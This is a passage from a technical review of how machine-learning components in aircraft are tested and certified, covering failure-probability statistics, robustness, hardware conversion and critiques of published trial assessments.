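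Testing a monitor requires failures for it to catch. Suppose the network fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the developer wants to show that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of those failures. The test needs 2,995 network failures, which take about three million demands to collect. Testing the combined system directly against a limit of one failure in a million demands would take just as long. The monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can establish some of its performance in another way, for instance by proving that it rejects every position too far from the satellite reading. They must then also show that the satellite reading is unlikely to be wrong at the same time as the network.

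### Accepting only less critical functions

Butler and Finelli saw two options and found neither very appealing: relax the reliability requirement, or stop trying to show by experiment that it is met. The draft ED-324/ARP6983 avoids the problem by limiting learned components to level C, which keeps them out of functions that would need the stricter figures. Level C is also the strictest level in the fleet table above for which a test is feasible.

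In their illustrative safety assessment, Durand and colleagues class their runway detector as a level C component, with a limit of 1 missed runway in 10,000 approaches. A zero-failure test of that limit would take 29,956 approaches. The company's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week, so it could have recorded that many in about 75 weeks. The actual test set contained 3,488 images from nine flights, far too few flights to support the limit without other evidence.

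The restriction works only if the severity classification stays correct. Failing to detect a runway is tolerable as long as the aircraft has other ways to find its position. If a later design removed the radio guidance, the same network might belong in level B or A, and the old evidence would no longer be enough.

### Simulating the dangerous cases more often

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous conditions more common than they are in operation and correct for this afterwards, a technique called *importance sampling*. Each simulated case x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in operation and q(x) is its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed cases divided by the total number of simulated cases.

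Suppose the sun is directly behind the sign in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the detector fails in a tenth of those. The failure probability is 1 in 100,000, so a simulation with realistic proportions would average one failure per 100,000 encounters. If engineers instead put the sun behind the sign in half of the encounters, each of those encounters has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 5,000 have the sun behind the sign, and the detector fails in about 500 of them. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a margin of error of roughly 9%.

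But the simulation also contains about 5,000 encounters without the sun behind the sign. If none of them failed, the upper limit on their failure probability is still 6 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, sixty times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. That estimate is right only if the engineers already know that nothing else makes the detector fail. Ray and Thakkar note a related weakness in rare-event methods, which often report a best estimate, or an interval that is accurate only for very large samples, whereas certification needs a bound that holds for the sample actually drawn.

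When engineers don't know where the dangerous cases are, a search program can look for them. Durand and colleagues described each simulated approach by its angle and its distance from the runway. Their program chose which approaches to simulate, used the results to draw an approximate map of where the detector fails, and estimated the overall failure probability from the map. After 33 rounds, the estimate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58 times the limit.

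They had stopped the search early to show what an applicant could do after a bad result. One option is to switch on the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, which they say would meet the limit. This excludes about 18% of cases under the distribution of distances they assumed. The developer should then repeat the estimate for the smaller domain with new data, because the data used to choose the boundary would make the result look too good.

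A two-dimensional map can't reveal failures that depend on a third variable, such as glare from a wet runway. The simulator must also reproduce the network's real failures. To check this, Durand and colleagues suggest flying some of the approaches that the search selected.

Another technique, *splitting*, divides a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. If an accident requires nine steps, each of which follows from the one before with a probability of 1 in 10, its probability is one in a billion. A few thousand simulator runs can be enough to estimate the probability of each step. Splitting works better for accidents that develop over time, such as two aircraft drifting towards each other, than for a sudden mistake on one image.

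### Proving part of the input space

Combining tests with proof, which saved so many runs on ordinary programs, can bring even very strict limits within reach. Let w be the probability that an input falls outside the proved region. If all failures must occur there, Ray and Thakkar calculate that the number of failure-free tests for 95% confidence drops to

n ≥ 3w / limit

For a limit of one in a billion, proof that covers 99.9% of use reduces the test from three billion cases to three million. If only one input in a million remains unproved, 3,000 cases are enough. If the unproved share is below one in a billion, the component meets the limit without testing.

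The calculation treats the operational profile as known exactly. If a developer believes w is 0.001 but it is actually 0.01, the limit calculated from the test is ten times too low. The test cases must also come from the unproved region. Ray and Thakkar's tool can generate such inputs directly, but a team collecting camera images has to wait for suitable scenes. If 1 encounter in 1,000 falls in the region, collecting three million cases would still take three billion encounters, though the team would have far fewer images to label.

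Proof also requires a definition of the right answer. Researchers have applied it to networks for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, which take only a few numbers as input. The MLEAP Consortium says such a network is meant to reproduce existing lookup tables, so its outputs can be checked against them. No such table exists for camera images. According to Durand and colleagues, proof tools are slow, limited to small networks of simple design, and don't scale to the models that aerospace uses. For images, proof is still limited to the neighbourhoods of individual pictures. Even a million such neighbourhoods would probably contain almost none of the images that a camera will deliver in service, so w would stay close to 1 and the test would hardly shrink.

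### Counting evidence from before the test

Few assessors could defend a complete prior for failure rates near one in a billion. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less, such as a single statement of confidence, and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Salako and Zhao's sceptical assessor in the previous section reasons this way.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the failure probability is at most 10⁻¹⁰ and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁹. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻¹⁰, the worst value in the permitted range. It puts the other 10% just above 10⁻⁹, where the component violates the claim but is most likely to pass the test anyway. With θ for the initial confidence, the confidence after n cases without a failure is

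θ · (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [ θ · (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + (1 − θ) · (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ]

| Initial confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free cases for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | none |

The method requires the assessor to defend only one number, and its mathematics can't add hidden optimistic assumptions. But a feasible test, such as one with a million cases, raises an initial confidence of 90% to only 90.01%, so the assessor must already be almost convinced before the test begins.

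Assessors need evidence for that initial confidence. With service experience alone, supporting a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at 90% confidence would take about 23 billion cases without a failure, which is more than the test it is meant to shorten. For conventional software, the development process can provide some of the evidence. An assessor of a camera network has much less evidence of this kind and would find 90% confidence hard to justify.

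## Robustness and performance on the target hardware

A failure probability is an average over everything the component meets in service, and two networks with the same average can behave very differently when conditions get worse. Suppose vibration blurs some of the sign detector's images, and two candidate networks cope with the blur as follows (the figures are made up):

| Blur | Share of encounters | Recall of network A | Recall of network B |
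|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 90% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 8% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Strong | 2% | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Weighted average | | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both networks reach the required recall of 0.9. But the component needs six detections in twelve images to confirm a sign, and under strong blur network B almost never detects a sign that often. If misses at each level of blur are independent, network A fails to confirm a sign in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters, which is within the limit of 2, while network B fails in about 400. Tests on ordinary sequences reveal this difference only if the sample includes enough blur, whereas in a robustness test the testers add the blur themselves.

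*Stability* means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here f is the model, x′ is a disturbed version of the input x, and the bars denote the size of a difference. The developer chooses δ to match the disturbances the sensor will produce and ε to match what the rest of the system can tolerate.

*Robustness* means acceptable behaviour under adverse or limiting inputs. A network that outputs "no sign" for every image is stable, because its output never changes, but it is not robust. A robust component may also change its output greatly, for instance by warning the crew that its images are unusable. The MLEAP Consortium notes that EASA's idea of robustness can differ from the one in ISO standards. A robustness requirement should therefore list the inputs it covers.

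### Raising the disturbance step by step

In a graded test, the team adds a disturbance to its test images in steps, such as one, two and three pixels of blur, and measures recall at each step. The requirement must specify a level of disturbance and the minimum recall at that level. The team can set the level by measuring how much the product's own camera shakes on a taxiing aircraft. If the resulting blur never exceeds three pixels, a network whose recall first falls below the minimum at four pixels passes with a small margin, while one that falls below it at two pixels fails.

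The team should compare the answers image by image. Suppose noise makes the network miss 30 of the 900 signs it had found and find 30 of the 100 it had missed. Recall is still 0.90, but 60 answers have changed, which suggests that many of them were close to the decision threshold.

Noise and blur change individual pixels. The MLEAP Consortium also distinguishes disturbances of objects, scenes and whole scenarios. Snow on half a sign would disturb an object, and a truck that hides the sign for most of the approach would disturb a scenario. A few lines of code can add noise, but these other disturbances require a simulator or a staged recording.

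Sensor faults need a different kind of test. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of an empty taxiway, the network will correctly report no sign in that picture while the aircraft passes a real one. Better training can't fix this, so the testers should check that another part of the system detects the fault, perhaps through a counter in each image.

The team tests both sides of each limit of the domain. The detector must still reach its required recall at just under 30 knots, and the monitor must report that the aircraft has left the domain at just over 30 knots. Testing combinations of limits quickly requires many tests, since ten parameters with a lower and an upper limit each give 1,024 corners. A team could start by combining limits that degrade the image in the same way, such as high speed and low light, which both tend to increase blur.

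### Proving a neighbourhood

Noise that makes each pixel of a 100 × 100 image up to two brightness levels lighter or darker can produce 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. *Formal local verification* covers all of them at once. The engineer gives a program the network, one image and the permitted change per pixel. The program proves that the network's answer stays the same for all these images, finds one that changes it, or runs out of time.

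The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network. Suppose the score for "sign" is a − b, with a = x and b = x − 0.1, so the score is always 0.1. If x can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. Treating these ranges separately gives a score between −0.1 and 0.3, which doesn't rule out a negative score. Splitting the range of x into four equal pieces gives a score of at least 0.05 in each, which proves that the score is always positive. But splitting each of ten inputs into four gives more than a million pieces. Better programs track how a and b vary together and split only where necessary, though hard cases can still take too long.

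An annual competition tests these programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen programs, compared with seven in the previous round, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The test problems range from the small ACAS Xu networks to image classifiers, including VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters in its standard form. This range is much wider than Durand and colleagues' 2023 comments on proof tools would suggest. But a network's inclusion doesn't mean that the programs can prove much about it, and a program scores nothing for a question it can't settle in time.

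The rules allow at most six hours for each set of related questions, which works out to 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100 images. At that rate, checking the sign detector's 26,393 test images could take one machine up to 66 days. One entrant in 2025 used a statistical method that handles larger networks, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A successful proof shows only that the answer stays the same for small changes to one image, not that the answer is correct. It also covers only the kind of change the engineer specified. If the camera moves slightly and the sign shifts by one pixel, the pixels at its edge may go from dark to bright, a much larger change than the two levels the proof covers. Such proofs are useful evidence about sensor noise but, as the previous section explained, weak evidence about the overall failure rate.

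The programs can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues warn that many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An answer very close to the decision threshold may therefore be different on the aircraft than in the proof.

### One failure probability or a separate requirement

EASA and the MLEAP Consortium treat robustness separately from performance on ordinary unseen data, but Pai would combine them. He argues that when a model fails on noisy or abnormal inputs, the underlying problem is that nobody adequately described those inputs and their frequency in the operational design domain. He points out that aviation already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software as a requirements problem. If the operational profile includes abnormal inputs, the permitted failure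 probability covers them too.

There is a good case for including robustness in a single failure probability instead of setting a separate requirement for it. A missed warning is equally dangerous whether dirt on the lens or an ordinary mistake caused it. A separate requirement, such as a recall of 0.8 under strong blur, may have no connection to the safety objective. With a single failure probability, the developer can calculate how much the blur matters.

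The case for separate requirements is that the calculation needs frequencies that are often unknown. Suppose the lens is dirty in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 encounters, and the detector fails in half of those. Dirt then causes between 0.5 and 50 failures per 10,000 encounters, against a limit of 2, so the calculation can't show whether the component is acceptable. A robustness test that shows the detector failing half the time with a dirty lens is useful straight away, because the developer can add a sensor for dirt. Deliberate attacks may have no meaningful frequency, since the attacker chooses when to strike. A single average also lets good results on clear days offset terrible ones in fog.

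Another problem with Pai's version is that he divides the permitted error per image (0.124) between ordinary and abnormal images, although dirt usually stays on the lens for all twelve images. If abnormal images account for 0.03 of that error and the network misses every image in the affected encounters, the component fails in 300 of every 10,000 encounters, which is 150 times the limit of 2. The developer should instead divide the limit per encounter between ordinary and abnormal conditions.

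With that correction, I think a developer can use both approaches, including rain and dirt in the failure probability where their frequencies are known and setting separate limits for attacks and other conditions without a usable frequency.

### Why the converted model gives different answers

The tests so far could all run on the developer's own computers, but the inference model on the aircraft may give different outputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes several causes. It is a joint report by EASA and the flight software company Daedalean.

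A network's number format may change when it moves to the product's hardware. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, but the hardware may run faster with 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.300 is rounded to 0.298. A single weight of 10 would make the range and the spacing ten times wider, and a weight of 0.03 would then be rounded to zero. Some converters also use sample images to set the range for intermediate results. If the sample contains only daylight images, results for snow could fall outside the range, and the converted model might match the original in daylight but not in snow.

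*Pruning* removes parts of the network that contribute little, usually followed by more training. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment in which pruning removed about 30% of the calculations from two image classifiers. The error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60% for one and from 6.96% to 6.94% for the other. The average error rates hardly changed, but the pruned networks may have made their mistakes on different images.

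Compilers and accelerator chips can change the order of calculations, which can change the result because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 leaves 0, but subtracting 1,000 before adding 0.4 gives 0.4. Conversion programs also differ in how they round numbers and arrange data, according to *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026), and some produce files that work only on a particular type of chip. Replacing the chip can therefore mean converting the model again and repeating the comparison.

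Cima and colleagues recommend pruning the network and reducing its numerical precision during training where these steps need further training, so that the first round of tests includes their effects. Repeating the sign detector's performance test on the product's hardware would take only about 44 minutes for 26,393 images at ten per second. The graded noise tests and the boundary cases are especially worth repeating there, because small numerical changes matter most when the network is already close to a wrong answer.

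### Showing that the two models are close enough

The strongest form of equivalence is identical output for every input, in which case all earlier results still apply. This is often impractical, so a developer may instead show that the outputs never, or only rarely, differ by more than a small amount.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, calculate how large the difference may be. The basic idea is that

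largest error of the converted model ≤ largest error of the trained model + largest difference between the two

Their example is a network that estimates the weight of a helicopter. The trained model's largest error was 0.55 on the model's output scale, and the limit was 1.0, which leaves a little under half a unit for the conversion. Other metrics leave much less. The strictest was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model explains. It was 0.841 and had to be at least 0.83, which by their calculation allows a difference of only 0.008. They then compared the outputs of several converted versions with the original on 4,288 samples:

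| Number format | Computer | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded processor | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | Server | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (BF16) | Server | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | no |
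| 10-bit integers | Server | 0.03 | no |

The version on the embedded processor kept almost all of the original's performance. The three versions that exceeded the margin may still meet the R² requirement, because the margin assumes the worst case for every sample. Their developer would have to measure R² directly to find out.

The margin looks too generous because its formula uses the trained model's average signed error, 0.017, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This is safe only if the conversion shifts every estimate by the same amount. With the average absolute error, 0.053, the reported figures give a margin of about 0.003, which would make FP16 borderline, though the embedded version would still pass easily.

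For a detector, the team can count the detections that a small change in score could reverse. Suppose the trained network misses 990 of 10,000 signs, and another 30 detections have scores within 0.01 of the threshold. If conversion can change a score by up to 0.01, the converted network might miss 1,020 signs. Its recall would then drop from 0.901 to 0.898, below the required 0.9, so the team would need to run the full test on the converted network.

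Comparing two models doesn't require labels, so large comparisons take much less work. If the difference stays within the margin on all 29,956 independent images from the operational profile, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it exceeds the margin on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images from that profile. Valot and colleagues suggest limiting the probability of exceeding the margin, and doubt that EASA's test on the original test set is always enough to check the conversion. Proof programs might eventually also help. The 2026 competition introduced a format for questions about several networks at once, which could in principle include whether the trained and converted models ever differ by more than the margin near a given image.

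### When a correct answer comes too late

On the aircraft, a correct detection is useless if it arrives after the pilot needs it. The sign detector has 1.2 seconds to process twelve images, so each may take no more than a tenth of a second. If some arrive too late, the component still needs six detections but has fewer chances to get them. With a recall of 0.9 and independent misses, the effect is large:

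| Images processed in time | Failed confirmations per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 16 |

Losing one image per encounter is enough to exceed the limit of 2. Testers therefore need the *worst-case execution time*, the longest that the calculation can take, as well as the average. Timing 10,000 images and reporting the slowest gives only the longest time observed, which may be shorter than the worst case. The test should also run alongside the other software that will share the computer, since competition for memory can slow the network.

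Powerful hardware can make the worst-case execution time harder to establish. Cima and colleagues estimate that detecting objects in six 12-megapixel images per second can take about ten trillion operations per second. When they did this work in 2020 and 2021, ordinary processors with aviation certification evidence were too slow for such networks. Graphics processors were fast enough, but their manufacturers kept much of the internal scheduling secret.

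Even a constant delay affects performance. If every result arrives 0.2 seconds late, the aircraft travels another three metres at full taxi speed, and the results from the last two of the twelve images come too late to use. The component then fails in 16 of every 10,000 encounters, although the network's recall on stored images is unchanged.

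## What published trial assessments found

Most published trials of learned components in aviation use too little independent data to support a safety claim, and some set a requirement without measuring anything against it. Few of the trials concern functions whose failure would cause serious harm. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and rated only three of the applications as hazardous.

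### Many images from few flights

Durand and colleagues had a clear safety objective for their runway detector, a limit of 1 missed runway in 10,000 approaches. They divided their images by flight:

| Use | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
| Training, simulated | none | 5,000 |
| Validation | 10 | 4,067 |
| Test | 9 | 3,488 |

No landing contributed images to both the training and test sets. Durand and colleagues also propose that a certification team keep the test images and give the developers only the results. They trained the network on every runway their cargo airline uses, at 65 airports, so that it would not be used on an unfamiliar one, which suits an airline with fixed routes.

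The finished network had an average precision of 0.89 for the box around the runway and 0.99 for the runway's corners. (*Average precision* combines precision and recall over a range of settings, and 1 is perfect.) Both scores are probably a little too high, because they are for the validation images, which the team used to choose the final version of the network. Durand and colleagues published no score for the nine test flights.

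Average precision doesn't measure how often an approach fails. The team's simulated estimate of 5.8 failures in 1,000 has no stated margin of error. It applies to single camera positions, while the limit applies to whole approaches. An aircraft passes through many positions on one approach, so a detector that fails three miles out may still find the runway two miles out. The rate per approach could be higher or lower than 5.8 in 1,000, depending on how long a miss must last to count as a failure, which Durand and colleagues don't specify.

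Even a perfect result on the nine test flights would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 28% per approach. If each of the 3,488 images could be counted as a separate approach, that limit would fall to about 9 in 10,000, which is still nine times too high.

Durand and colleagues argue that an authority needs to trace only the finished model and its test data, much as it does for hardware. They consider records of the training good practice but less important for certification. EASA's objectives also cover the training.

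The trial demonstrated a workable way to estimate a failure probability from a safety limit. The estimate depends on assumptions about the simulator and about how the aircraft flies, for example, that approach angles average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3.

### A perfect score on familiar lamps

ADIMA, a system from the University of Stuttgart, lets an aircraft's computers recognise which LED lamps are connected to them. It measures each lamp's voltage at a series of currents. One network, an *autoencoder*, compresses this curve into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the device is old, broken or not an LED at all. If the curve looks normal, a second network identifies the LED's colour.

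The design could control cabin lighting (level D) or emergency lighting (level A). Luettig and colleagues use the class "hazardous" for a complete failure to recognise the emergency lamps. If the system mistook another device for an LED, it could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. They require the check on each LED's health to have "minimal 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives", which presumably means that the check may reject at most 5% of working LEDs and accept fewer than 1% of broken ones. They justify these percentages by citing the hazards of a wrong answer, but don't calculate them from an acceptable failure probability.

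The team measured 20 LEDs in each of four colours, 20 times each, which gave 1,600 curves. It then picked training and validation curves at random, so measurements of the same LED could be in both sets. The colour network made no errors on either set, but the data came from only 80 LEDs, and the network had probably been trained on curves from most of them. Even if it had been trained on none of them, a perfect score on 80 LEDs would show only that its error rate was below 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

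The networks did less well on other data:

| Data | Colour network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| New LEDs | All colours right | Took 14% for aged |
| Artificially aged LEDs, 1,600 curves | 83.3% of colours right | Took 16.5% for new |
| Motors, 400 curves from 20 motors | Always wrong | Rejected them |
| Empty connections, 400 curves | Always wrong | Rejected them |

The colour network usually gave its wrong answers a confidence score of 100%, so the score can't be used to catch them. The system therefore depends on the autoencoder to reject unsuitable devices first.

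Luettig and colleagues accept the 14% and 16.5% because an aged LED still lights up and a new one may have a short life ahead of it. This is reasonable, but the requirement is meant to ensure that the system tells working LEDs from broken ones, and that remains untested. The team had only four broken LEDs. Catching all four would support an upper limit of 53% on the share of broken LEDs that the system accepts. Showing that this share is below 1% would require testing 299 broken LEDs and catching them all.

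A third person, who had collected neither the training data nor the main test data, measured LEDs at different temperatures. These measurements included a different type of green LED, which behaves electrically like a blue one. The autoencoder accepted its measurements, and the colour network classified them as blue. The colour network also misclassified some yellow LED measurements at higher temperatures. The temperature data included only one LED per colour, so the team couldn't tell whether the heat or the particular LED caused these errors.

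Luettig and colleagues list 13 EASA objectives, or parts of objectives, that they did not cover. These include the generalisation bound and its verification (LM-04 and LM-14), the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11), the final checks of data and tests (DM-08, LM-16 and IMP-12) and independent quality assurance (QA-01). They consider seven of the 13 unnecessary for level D cabin lighting, but all seven would matter for emergency lighting. The testing was only partly independent, because the person who collected the main test data also did the analysis and wrote the implementation.

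The team also tried the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. Under this framework, an applicant argues that the specified behaviour is what people want (intent), that the product behaves as specified (correctness) and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The team then looked for *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail. The team could not show that its list of operating conditions was complete, had no measure of how much test data was enough, and did not know whether it had found every source of unwanted behaviour.

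The two checks complement each other. A developer could fix most of the gaps on the EASA list with more work, but the defeaters mostly concern questions that have no accepted method yet.

### A score of 74.7 out of 100

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, assessed a network that finds military and civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft. They treated it as a level D component. When they added random noise to the validation images to test its robustness, the network still reached 79% precision and 75% recall. They described the loss of performance as minimal and considered the component ready for level D use.

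The number of vehicles in the images was not reported. If there were 100, the 95% interval for a recall of 75% would run from about 65% to 83%, and if there were 1,000, from about 72% to 78%.

Sridhar and colleagues graded 14 activities, from dataset quality to version control, and combined the grades into a weighted score of 74.7, which they call "moderate assurance". The network's measured performance carries less than 9% of the weight. It received 95 points, but a zero would have lowered the overall score only to 66.4, or "limited assurance", one grade above "insufficient".

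The individual grades are more useful than the total. Monitoring after certification received only 55 points and usability 52, which shows the developers what to improve. At level D, the lack of a proven failure probability is not necessarily a defect. But at a higher level, the score could not replace a proven failure probability, because good documentation can't compensate for a detector that misses too much.

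### Failure as an error above a threshold

Some components estimate a quantity, such as a distance, and are almost never exactly right. The developer has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Torino written with the helicopter division of Leonardo, proposes this measure:

exceedance rate = number of cases with an error above the threshold / number of all cases

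The example is a hypothetical landing aid for helicopters. A network takes twelve seconds of measurements, such as speed and height, and predicts how far the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change in the next ten seconds. The system uses the prediction to show the pilot a correction towards the runway's centreline. Misleading guidance would be a major failure, so the component belongs in level C.

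The permitted exceedance rate depends on the severity of the failure:

| Severity | Limit over all test cases | Limit in each difficult group of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% − ε | 15% |
| Major | 5% − ε | 7.5% |
| Hazardous | 3% − ε | 4.5% |
| Catastrophic | 1% − ε | 1.5% |

Here ε is a margin for the difference between the test result and performance in use, and Dalla Corte wants 99.99% confidence that it is large enough. He suggests calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality. A test on about 12,400 independent cases would give a margin of two percentage points, so the landing aid would be allowed to exceed the threshold in at most 3% of them. With about 49,500 cases, the margin would shrink to one point and the permitted rate would rise to 4%.

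A separate limit applies to difficult conditions, such as landings in strong gusts. If the component exceeds that limit, the developer must exclude those conditions from the component's domain or improve the model.

The percentage limits in the thesis have little connection to aviation's safety objectives. From minor to catastrophic failures, the limit drops by a factor of ten, while the acceptable probability per flight hour drops by a factor of a million. Dalla Corte chose values he considered ambitious but achievable, and he expects monitors, backup functions and human oversight to provide the rest of the protection.

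The threshold is also generous. Dalla Corte derives it from a navigation standard that allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles on approach, and arrives at 0.0033 degrees of both latitude and longitude. This is about 370 metres north to south and, at a latitude of 45 degrees, 260 metres east to west. Runways are rarely more than 60 metres wide, so guidance that pointed well to one side of the runway could still count as correct.

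A much simpler program might even pass the test by assuming that the helicopter will keep its present speed and direction for ten seconds. That prediction would be wrong by 260 metres only if the helicopter accelerated at about 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for the whole ten seconds, which is very unlikely on a stable approach. Meeting the 5% limit would therefore not show that the network predicts any better than the simpler program.

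As a possible extension, Dalla Corte converts the exceedance rate into failures per flight hour. Suppose the network makes five predictions a second, exceeds the threshold in 5% of them, and misleads the pilot only after several large errors in a row. His formulas then give:

| Large errors in a row that mislead the pilot | Failures per flight hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | almost certain |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.001 |
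| 7 | 0.000002 |

If a failure required seven errors in a row, or 1.4 seconds of errors, the component would appear to meet the objective of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure. But the formulas hold only if errors are independent, and successive predictions would share 59 of their 60 sets of measurements. If large errors came in long runs, the guidance could be misleading for about three minutes of every hour. Dalla Corte acknowledges that the assumptions are strong and leaves the conversion out of his proposed requirements.

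### Targets for speech, damage and traffic

The MLEAP Consortium chose three aviation tasks for its experiments and gave each a performance target.

| Task | Target |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control radio | At most 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speed of speech |
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables with a network | A complete match with the tables |

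None of these targets is a failure probability, so a safety engineer couldn't enter them in a fault tree without knowing which errors do harm. A wrong runway number could be dangerous, for example, but a wrong word in a greeting would not matter. If one word in ten is wrong and errors are independent, only 35% of ten-word instructions contain no mistakes.

The damage target is easier to test. Showing with 95% confidence that an inspection system finds at least 95% of dents would require it to miss no more than 17 of the 522 dent photographs in the test set. The set has only three lightning strikes, so even finding all of them would show only that the miss rate is below 63%, with the same confidence.

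Even a complete match with the ACAS Xu tables would leave open how the network behaves in situations that fall between two entries.

The visual traffic detector that Cima and colleagues use as their example needs a requirement for the whole system as well as one for the network. It looks for other aircraft in camera images, including those without equipment to announce their position. One version only informs the pilot, and another passes its detections to a fully autonomous flight computer. Both operate by day in good visibility, but a missed aircraft would be far more dangerous without a pilot on the lookout.

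The system cuts each 12-megapixel image into squares of 512 × 512 pixels, at least 54 per image. At one image a second, the network examines about 194,000 squares an hour. If it wrongly reported an aircraft in 1 of every 10,000 squares, it would produce about 19 false detections an hour. Conventional software then combines detections from successive images into tracks and passes on only confirmed tracks, which removes some false detections. The false alarm rate for confirmed tracks is therefore the one that matters to the pilot, and testers have to measure it on real image sequences.

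### How the evidence compares

| Component | Test data | Separation from training data | Stated confidence | Link to a safety objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector (Durand and colleagues) | 3,488 images from 9 flights, plus simulated cases | No shared landings, but published scores are for the validation set | None | Limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches |
| ADIMA (Luettig and colleagues) | 1,600 curves from 80 LEDs, plus aged LEDs and other devices | Training and validation sets can share LEDs | None | Severity of failures only |
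| Vehicle detector (Sridhar and colleagues) | Size not reported | Validation images with added noise | None | Level D, without a failure limit |
| Landing aid (Dalla Corte) | None, hypothetical case | Requires a separate test set | 99.99% required | Level C, with limits chosen partly for feasibility |

A safety engineer couldn't get an upper bound on a failure probability from any of these trials. The runway detector's limit comes from a safety assessment but has no confidence level, and there are no data to go with the landing aid's confidence level.

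### Approvals that were expected

The traffic detector's developer applied for certification in December 2021, according to Daedalean's website. In April 2022 the FAA and EASA each issued a paper on how to handle the project's unusual features. Daedalean then planned to have the detector certified at level C in 2023 and to upgrade its technology to level B a year later for emergency landings without a pilot.

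Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean hoped for approval by early 2025. The date slipped to the end of that year, the target Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur gave Scerri in an undated interview. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also undated, expected the first European applications within twelve months, starting with systems that warn pilots when they might run off the end of a runway. None of these accounts reports an approval, and it is unclear whether one has followed.

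Approval would not necessarily make the performance evidence public. The published version of Daedalean's study with EASA omits some details for confidentiality, and an applicant might well withhold its test results for the same reason.

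## Accepting the result and reassessing after changes

An authority has to decide whether an applicant's test results are good enough. That decision is easier to defend if the authority and the applicant agreed on the acceptance criteria before the test. EASA suggests that authorities hold early, non-binding technical talks with applicants, partly to avoid late surprises. In a European project, the agreement could go into a Certification Review Item, one of the documents EASA can use to apply its Concept Paper to a particular case.

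For the sign detector, the agreed acceptance criteria might look like this:

| Subject | What the developer records before the test |
|---|---|
| Component | One inference model, identified by its checksum, with its camera, hardware and confirmation threshold |
| Missed signs | Pass with no failed confirmations in 14,978 encounters (limit of 2 in 10,000, 95% confidence) |
| False alerts | Pass with at most 8 on the same flights, about 30,000 flight hours, if false alerts may use half of the 10⁻³ objective |
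| Doubtful cases | Leave out an encounter only if the recording equipment failed, and otherwise count it as a failure |
| Further attempts | How many the developer may make, and how strict each one is |

The criteria should follow the safety requirements closely. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must detect stop signs in 95% of images within 80 metres. It must also report false signs in fewer than 1% of images and locate each sign to within 1.2 metres. The paper combines these requirements into one criterion, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and says the developer must show that this score satisfies all three. Three separate thresholds would be safer, as with the F scores for pedestrian detectors.

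### The report and the safety argument

A reviewer should be able to pick any failure in the test report and trace it to the recording, the label, the model file and the requirement. The report also has to list every earlier attempt, including those the team abandoned, because the meaning of a pass depends on the number of attempts.

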